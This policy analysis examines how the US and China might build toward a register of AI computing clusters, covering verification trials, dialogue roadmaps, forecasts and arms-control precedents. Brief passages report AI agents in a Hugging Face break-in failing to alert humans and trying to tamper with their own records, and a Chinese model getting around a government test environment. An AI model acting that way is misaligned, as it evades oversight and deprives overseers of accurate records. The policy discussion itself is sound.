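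Experts disagree about what went wrong at the 2024 talks in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society blames both sides for sending generalists from bodies with no technical capacity or authority over advanced models. Either way, the next delegations would need people who understand the tests and people who can approve the results.

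Both countries have openly available models, so each could run the other's test on one of these models and compare scores without exposing a secret system. This would mainly give technical officials on both sides some practice in working together. It would do little for a register, because a state can declare its chips without discussing how it tests models.

### Trials and a first visit

In a joint verification trial, the two sides test ways of checking each other at a site neither minds showing the other. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as evidence that rivals can develop such methods together while competing over weapons. A 1974 treaty had limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure an explosion's size. In 1988 Soviet specialists measured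 an American test in Nevada, and American specialists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December.

A trial of ways to count AI chips could use a hall of 1,000 older chips. The organisers would secretly add 100 more, leave them switched off, and ask each team how many chips the building held. A thousand H100s at full power draw about 700 kilowatts, which a meter would register, but it would miss the 100 that were off. The teams would have to look inside the racks or find another method. Baker and colleagues list similar work that remains to be done, including suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, and small clusters that both sides can physically secure. They also want red teams to try to defeat the methods.

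A trial would also show each government how to fool the sensors. That is a reason to run it early, while the teams can still fix the weaknesses and neither country's real declaration depends on the result.

In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) propose that the Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia National Laboratories, where they work, organise dialogues on AI as a neutral third party. The center brought together American and Russian scientists on arms control in the 1990s. Sandia is an American nuclear weapons laboratory, however, so Beijing would probably prefer Singapore as the organiser.

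A visit to a working data centre could come before any of this equipment is ready, because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, physical access can often substitute for it. In the United States the owner's consent would be enough for a single visit, so Trump could arrange one without Congress if a company agreed.

Choosing the pair of sites would be difficult. If Chinese officials toured Abilene and Americans toured Horinger, the Chinese would mostly confirm what Crusoe has published, while the Americans would learn which chips Huawei uses and in what numbers. Beijing might offer a public computing centre instead, and Washington would then offer a site that revealed equally little. Even those visits would settle practical matters, such as whether inspectors may bring cameras and who escorts them. Belfield proposes limiting inspectors to a few randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters,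 to protect trade secrets.

### From a private total to a registry

A confidential exchange of totals would be the first step to show each government the other's whole capacity, including whatever part the armed forces agreed to count. Each would have to finish its own count first, which would help it prepare a list of sites.

China's Foreign Ministry lacks the rank to direct the industry ministry or the National Development and Reform Commission, which hold most of the data, according to Asia Society. He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart, is better placed because his personal network still has influence in the Commission, though another vice premier formally oversees it. This is one advantage of having trade negotiators run the AI talks.

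Each side would learn more from the second year's total than from the first, because a government that had invented one figure would have to invent a second one consistent with it. But the second total might never arrive, because a government can stop reporting, as China did with its plutonium.

An international registry would differ from this exchange because other governments and an independent staff would learn about both countries, even if Washington and Beijing learned nothing new about each other. Trump rejects centralised control and China wants developing countries to have a say, so the two could easily stop at a private exchange. An international body might still be worth having, as the 2023 interruption of New START suggests, because its staff could keep collecting reports from other members while the two main powers were quarrelling.

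### Five roadmaps and where they diverge

| Roadmap | Early steps | Furthest step | Does it include computing capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Regular meetings of technical experts | Possibly red lines, and a wider network without regulatory power | No |
| Asia Society | Technical channels with political oversight | Narrow confidence-building measures | No |
| Camp and Bachman | A choice of four kinds of dialogue | Not fixed | No |
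| Scher and colleagues | Leaders' declaration, chip tracking, limited declarations | A global halt, then safe superintelligence | Yes, from the first stage |
| Belfield | Shared model testing by friendly governments | Trial audits of data centres | Yes, among allies |

MacCarthy and Schonander are the most cautious. They want experts to share ways of finding and reducing risks such as cyberattacks, without aiming for a treaty "or even shared norms". Red lines might follow once gradual confidence-building had restored some trust. They follow Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who wants "parallel" action in which neither side's steps depend on the other's. Their model is the 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, which each president would have done anyway.

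That rule works for the first four steps in the ladder but not for visits and totals, which neither government would offer without getting the same in return. A dialogue that kept strictly to that advice, which leaves anything more ambitious to separate talks, could therefore prepare for a declaration but never produce one.

Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years that combines technical channels, political oversight and narrow measures on risks both sides already recognise. The process would start with cybersecurity and biological misuse, and would cover loss of control over AI only in the most optimistic case. Asia Society disagrees with the Brookings commentary about what makes a dialogue last. It argues that a purely technical exchange would lack authority, while a leaders' endorsement without capable agencies produces "a channel rather than a process".

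Camp and Bachman suggest several steps, in no fixed order: talks on military AI, a leaders' summit, unofficial dialogues with more engineers, and cooperation with Britain or Japan if working with China proves impossible. They would concentrate on military uses because Trump doesn't want to burden companies. That focus suits a register poorly, since military clusters are the hardest to declare and commercial ones the easiest. Some of the steps have already happened, with this year's summits and the understanding on military AI that Bessent reported.

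Only Scher and colleagues would have the two countries disclose computing capacity to each other near the start. Their staged sketch also includes a joint promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and, later, advance notice of large training runs. It leaves tests of verification until the third stage, after disclosure, whereas the ladder above puts trials first. Their order gets figures on record sooner, but the ladder's order keeps each government from relying on numbers that nobody yet knows how to check. They separately suggest working now with countries that have sizable AI capabilities to share the locations of large data centres.

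Belfield would start with tests by government safety institutes, then agree standards at summits, try remote monitoring, and audit data centres last. He thinks China is more likely to stay outside his proposed agency than to join it, because of general antagonism, its objections to export controls, and Western fears of espionage. His plan would involve an international body early but might never lead to a US–China register.

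### Do small steps lead to large ones?

All these plans assume that easy cooperation makes hard cooperation more likely, and the historical record is mixed. The IAEA's history supports the assumption. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It agreed on its model text for broader inspections about thirteen years after its founding, and today 178 countries belong to it, according to Belfield.

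Smaller steps do not always lead to verification or arms control agreements. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began exchanging annual reports in 1987, but the effort to add verification collapsed in 2001. The United States and China have had hotlines and military talks since 1998 but have not reached a bilateral arms control agreement.

In other cases, it is harder to tell whether a smaller step led to a larger one. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and on the partial test ban less than two months later, but the hotline may not have led to the treaty, because the Cuban Missile Crisis had already frightened both governments into wanting some agreement. The 1988 experiment helped a treaty that the two sides had signed 14 years earlier, by solving a measuring problem after they had already decided what they wanted to measure.

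The small steps that led to larger ones mostly produced something the larger step needed, such as a corps of inspectors or a tested instrument, and governments already wanted the larger step or soon came to want it. Annual reports that nobody checked contributed much less. This evidence suggests that a common unit of measurement and a joint trial would do more to prepare for a register of AI clusters than another statement about human control. But they wouldn't make governments want a register, and no AI treaty is currently held up by an unsolved technical problem.

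A long sequence is also fragile if every step depends on the one before. If the two governments had an 80% chance of moving from each step to the next, their chance of completing all seven moves from the channel to the registry would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

### Stopping at the easy part

Critics can reasonably fear that easy steps will replace hard ones. A hotline lets two presidents announce progress without doing anything more. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that after Shenzhen both sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but made no major breakthrough.

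MacCarthy and Schonander would reply that no harder agreement was available. They reject McGuire's suggestion that the talks aim for some constraints on both countries' AI, and they think even the red lines Paul Triolo proposes are more than the next phase of talks can deliver. If they are right, a hotline would not displace a harder agreement. This is difficult to test because nobody can observe what the two governments would have agreed to without the hotline.

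Negotiators can lower the risk by writing the next step and its date into each agreement, so that a missed deadline would at least be visible. For example, the promised action plan could give a working group on units six months to report.

### Teaching the other side

Technical exchange can also leak know-how. To find out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, testers need to know how such an attack works and how to extract that knowledge from the model. An American executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of models with advanced cyber abilities. Asia Society reports that the benchmark for these tests would be classified, partly because it could reveal offensive methods. That would make it hard for the United States to share the benchmark with China.

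Requests for access raise the same suspicion. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without using it, but in Washington this sounds like a demand for American technology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep such access off the agenda.

Cooperation on preventing chemical, biological and nuclear misuse of AI may be a safer first step, because neither government wants those abilities to spread to anyone else. The US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024, and the agency and Anthropic have built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. They are sharing the method behind the filter with other developers, so some safety work can be shared without revealing the secrets it relies on.

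The objection about leaks hardly applies to the steps that count chips, because agreeing on a unit, publishing the size of a data centre or exchanging a total requires no access to a model. Baker and colleagues accept that verification equipment could expose secrets, so they propose that both sides vet it and restrict what it can record. A government that feared leaks could skip the exchange of testing methods and still agree to a register.

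### Losing the race with AI

The objection that these steps would take too long is stronger. If each of the seven took six months, the two governments would not reach a registry until mid-2030, well after Trump leaves office. Scher and colleagues warn that delay raises the risk of developments that would make robust monitoring impossible, such as the spread of chips, a looser supply chain, and AI systems that speed up AI research. In 2025 they wrote that some independent experts' median estimates for when AI research would be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033. A registry agreed after that might be accurate but of little help in judging who could build the most dangerous systems.

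Governments don't have to take these steps one at a time. Standards officials could work on units while engineers run a trial and companies publish their figures. Baker and colleagues also note that severe threats have led to quick cooperation before, as after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that pilot projects now will determine whether governments find "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies" when they start looking.

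There is a case for starting with the work that takes longest and requires the least trust. A president could approve a visit in a day, but a national count of clusters would probably take months, and nobody has built the sensors yet.

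## When might the two governments agree, and what would change their minds?

Nobody seems to have published a date or a probability for the United States and China declaring their clusters to an international body. Experts mostly argue about what would have to happen first. Forecasters have estimated the probability of broader agreements, and most of their estimates are low.

### Judgements without dates

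Scher and colleagues write that "there does not yet exist the political will" for the agreement they propose. They expect governments to want one after understanding the risks better, but they don't say when that will be. They also think a halt agreed only by Washington and Beijing would fail within a couple of years, when the next closest country caught up. A register that limits nothing doesn't have this problem, so the two governments wouldn't need to wait for others to join.

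Baker and colleagues think a shock could speed things up, such as a terrorist attack using AI, a crisis that nearly ended in disaster, or clear experimental evidence of a severe threat. Governments acted quickly in the precedents they cite. Washington and Moscow had a hotline eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis and a partial test ban within ten months. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council took 17 days to pass a resolution obliging every state to act against terrorist financing, and it asked them to report on their progress within 90 days.

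But none of these agreements required much disclosure. Each side monitored the test ban with its own instruments, and the reports after 2001 mostly described laws and police work. The precedents show that frightened governments can agree quickly, but they are weaker evidence that those governments would quickly show each other something they had been hiding.

Other experts expect less. MacCarthy and Schonander think even red lines would come only after a long period of confidence-building. McGuire suspects that September's modest results are near the limit of what is possible. Asia Society's estimate of one to two years covers only the first narrow measures.

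### What forecasters have put numbers on

In early June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, gave a 9% chance that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. A narrower question, listed beside Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate*, was about a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Two older questions in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* concern any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development.

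| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | June 2026 | 144 | 9% before 2029 |
| US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI | June 2026 | 110 | 5% before 2030 |
| Both are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | August 2025 | 22 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| Both sign such a treaty | August 2025 | 26 | 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035, 50% by 2040 |

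None of these questions mentions clusters, a registry or inspectors. The older pair comes closest, because a treaty that set up a register would monitor AI development without limiting it. If the two small groups of forecasters were comparable, their forecasts imply about a 38% chance that a treaty signed by 2030 would not yet bind both countries by then. That is plausible, since the US Senate has to approve treaties.

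The older forecasts have also fallen. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* showed a 35% chance of signature by 2030 and 71% by 2040. The question had only 19 forecasters then and 26 in August, so a few newcomers could have caused the drop. Trump's return to office is another possible cause. All the forecasts in the table predate the Hugging Face break-in and the September summit.

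*AI and the Next Global Order*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research institute, came closer to asking about an inspection body. It asked how likely it was that a binding treaty on frontier AI would be in force by 2035, with verification "beyond voluntary reporting" and comparable to IAEA safeguards. A treaty could count even if the United States or China hadn't joined.

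Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* summarises a survey of 362 people, conducted between April and June 2026. The written summary gives no figure for the treaty question. More than 80% of respondents expected little coherence in AI governance by 2035, with a median score of 29 out of 100. A plurality thought a US–China deal would be the most likely source of a binding global framework, though CFR calls that a "dim prospect". The question assumed that a framework would emerge, so the answers don't show that respondents expected one. Of those who gave their location, 84% lived in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey mainly shows what American experts think.

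### A serious accident

More than 70% of CFR's respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. CFR's article also calls an accident the most likely trigger for change, but CFR asked respondents only what would follow if one happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. A register created after such an event could come decades too late to be useful.

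The break-in at Hugging Face in July is the best test so far of whether an incident would change the governments' minds. None of the OpenAI agents involved alerted a human, and at least a fifth were interested in tampering with their own records, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. It's difficult to show that the attack changed American policy much. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the restart of US–China talks to 7 April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue five weeks later, two months before the break-in. The incident may have influenced Bessent's proposal for an alert system ten weeks after it, but Xiao had suggested something similar in May.

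The first reaction in China was partly satisfaction, because Hugging Face had used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack after American models refused to help. Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, quote Chinese experts who took this as an argument for openness and against technology barriers. *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, had a more worried tone and described a fault line in AI security governance that could no longer be ignored. A newspaper run by China's science ministry covered the investigations prominently and in neutral language but, according to ChinaTalk, mentioned no policy measures. ChinaTalk's writers concluded that Beijing expected the threat to reach China eventually but didn't yet feel much urgency.

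The clearest official response came in September from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* reports that he named Mythos and an OpenAI model as possible risks to China's critical infrastructure and called for stronger AI security. He did not ask Chinese companies to slow down, according to Antena 3's *Amenință direct securitatea noastră*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report. The summary also says that Chinese officials had raised AI safety with American officials in the preceding weeks, while warning them not to ban Chinese open-source models. The summer's events probably made both governments more willing to talk about incidents, but there is no sign that either became more willing to disclose its computing capacity.

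This is weak evidence of how a worse accident would affect the two governments, because the attack killed nobody and both companies involved were American. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, discussing military AI, expects fatal mistakes to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", according to VOA. But if an American system caused a catastrophe in China, Beijing might suspect an attack and close itself off further.

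The type of accident matters too. Analysts had already measured OpenAI's largest clusters, and a register would not have stopped its agents. An accident at a cluster that nobody abroad knew about would be a much better argument for a register.

The online essay *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* suggests signing a treaty now whose limits apply only once serious threats appear. This would suit two governments that disagree about how soon the danger will come. They would still have to define in advance what triggers the limits, and they could enforce the limits promptly only if they already knew where the clusters were. They would therefore have to declare their clusters at the start, when they were least worried about the danger.

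### Rough equality

By a common account, American and Soviet talks on long-range missiles became possible in 1969 because Moscow had nearly caught up. A country far ahead has little reason to bargain, and one far behind fears that an agreement will keep it behind.

The United States has far more computing capacity than China. In June, Metaculus forecasters expected it to still have about 63% of the world's AI computing performance at the start of 2028, compared with Epoch AI's present figure of 72%, but the forecast doesn't show how much of the difference would go to China. American policy aims to preserve the gap. The Straits Times reports that Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, but only when they are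 no longer the most advanced.

The models are much closer. On three measures of ability, Metaculus forecasters expected the American lead at the start of 2027 to be only about two months. A gap that small could make Beijing more interested in safety. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" that worry Americans, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Huawei sells the chips they would use to do that, so he has an interest in that conclusion. His view may also be out of date, because in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

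Equality would matter less for a register without limits, unless Beijing expected a cap to follow.

### Fear of losing control

Chinese official documents have become more explicit about this fear each year. In September 2024, a framework published under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance said future AI might copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The September 2026 version warns of a "self-accelerating trend" that could exceed human control. But Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering", because it sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

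The White House has published nothing as stark. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but added that it had bad elements and needed watching. The most vocal concern in Washington comes from Congress, where Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

A frightened government may start by tightening control at home. Kyle Chan argues that China will have to see AI safety as a domestic priority before it takes meaningful action, as happened with climate policy. The comparison is somewhat encouraging because China's position on climate shifted within six years. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, it resisted outside checks on its emissions promises. By 2015, when air pollution had become a serious political problem in Chinese cities, it accepted the Paris Agreement, under which countries report their emissions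 and experts review the reports in a way that is "non-intrusive" and respects sovereignty. The comparison is limited, though, because emissions aren't a military secret and outsiders could already estimate China's from its fuel use.

### Cheap and discreet verification

Each government would have less to lose by declaring its clusters if checking the declaration revealed less. Harack and colleagues, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, conclude that existing hardware is enough to verify some AI agreements, but that others need major investment. Verifying rules on data centres would take a few years of serious effort, which neither government appears to have started. If they began in 2027, the verification equipment might be ready by about 2030.

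Besides the sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and secured clusters already described, Baker and colleagues list several missing tools:

- a way to compare a finished chip with its published design, to catch hidden backdoors
- devices that copy the traffic between chips, and a method to confirm from it that a cluster ran only the work its owner claims
- tests that detect fake training data and code

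Most items on this list would help verify declarations of how chips are used. Inspectors could check a declaration of who owns the chips by counting them, if they had the right to enter buildings and follow up on suspicions. Better technology would make these visits less intrusive, but it matters much more for an agreement on what the chips may do. Funding for the technology would be an early sign of interest, and Baker and colleagues suggest DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as one possible funder.

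### A new president

A new president in 2029 might not make a declaration more likely. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. If so, Beijing has a reason to settle with him before he leaves office. But Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump was less able to deliver on his promises after the midterms.

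A Democratic president could revive Biden's order that companies report their clusters, which would give Washington a list to exchange, but might also be tougher on China. A later president could easily reverse such a step, just as Trump twice withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement after his predecessors had joined it.

A change of leader seems less likely in Beijing. The Communist Party holds its next congress in 2027, and few observers expect Xi to step down. Vaynman's argument that rivals become more open to agreements after such a change would therefore apply mainly to Washington.

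### When higher stakes make secrecy worth more

All of this assumes that governments become more willing to cooperate as AI becomes more powerful. They could become less willing. Coe and Vaynman's inequality shows why. In the earlier example, when an attempt to cheat had a 10% chance of success, the watching state needed a 22% chance of detecting it. If success becomes worth 80 instead of 40 and nothing else changes, the requirement is

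0.1 + 0.9t ≥ (0.1 × 80 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.7

so t has to be at least 67%. At 120, even certain detection wouldn't be enough. But if the value of avoiding the race also doubles, from 10 to 20, the required chance is only 28%.

Whether the two governments agree depends on which grows faster, their belief that advanced AI is mainly a route to dominance or their belief that a race would end in disaster for everyone. The first makes a government put more weight on winning and need much closer monitoring of its rival, while the second makes it put more weight on avoiding a race. The more useful a government's AI secrets would be to its rival, the less access to its clusters it can safely allow.

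Recent behaviour partly supports the pessimists. In June the American government temporarily restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most capable models. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July that the government still limited the stronger one, Mythos 5, to approved American users. China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium just as the stock was about to grow. In CFR's survey, 53% thought a US–China conflict would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest this may be because both governments would guard their advances more tightly.

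### How long nuclear arms control took

American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in July 1988, under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. How long this took depends on when one starts counting. The last column shows the date reached by adding each interval to May 2024, when the US and China held their first official talks on AI.

| Starting point | Time to first inspections | Equivalent date for AI |
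|---|---|---|
| American plan for international control of atomic energy, June 1946 | 42 years | 2066 |
| Test-ban negotiations, October 1958 | almost 30 years | early 2054 |
| Talks on long-range missiles, November 1969 | almost 19 years | end of 2042 |
| Talks on intermediate-range missiles, November 1981 | six and a half years | end of 2030 |

The United States and the Soviet Union declared their long-range weapons before they accepted inspections. They first exchanged agreed figures in 1979, almost ten years after their talks opened. The same interval from the first US-China talks on AI would end at the end of 2033. When Moscow agreed to supply its numbers, the chief Soviet negotiator reportedly said that he and the Americans had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history. The figures were national totals by type of weapon, not lists of sites.

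The table could easily make the process look too slow, because most of the delay was political. The talks began in 1981, broke down in 1983 and resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Inspectors were at work about three years later. The 1988 inspectors also had to confirm that missiles had been destroyed, which is much more than a register would require.

The missile comparison could also make the process look too easy. A missile base could stay in use for decades, so a list from 1979 was still informative in 1988. AI chips become obsolete within several years, so negotiations at the same pace might produce a register of machines that no longer mattered. The comparison also includes only rivals who eventually agreed. The United States and China have both had nuclear weapons since 1964, and neither inspects the other's.
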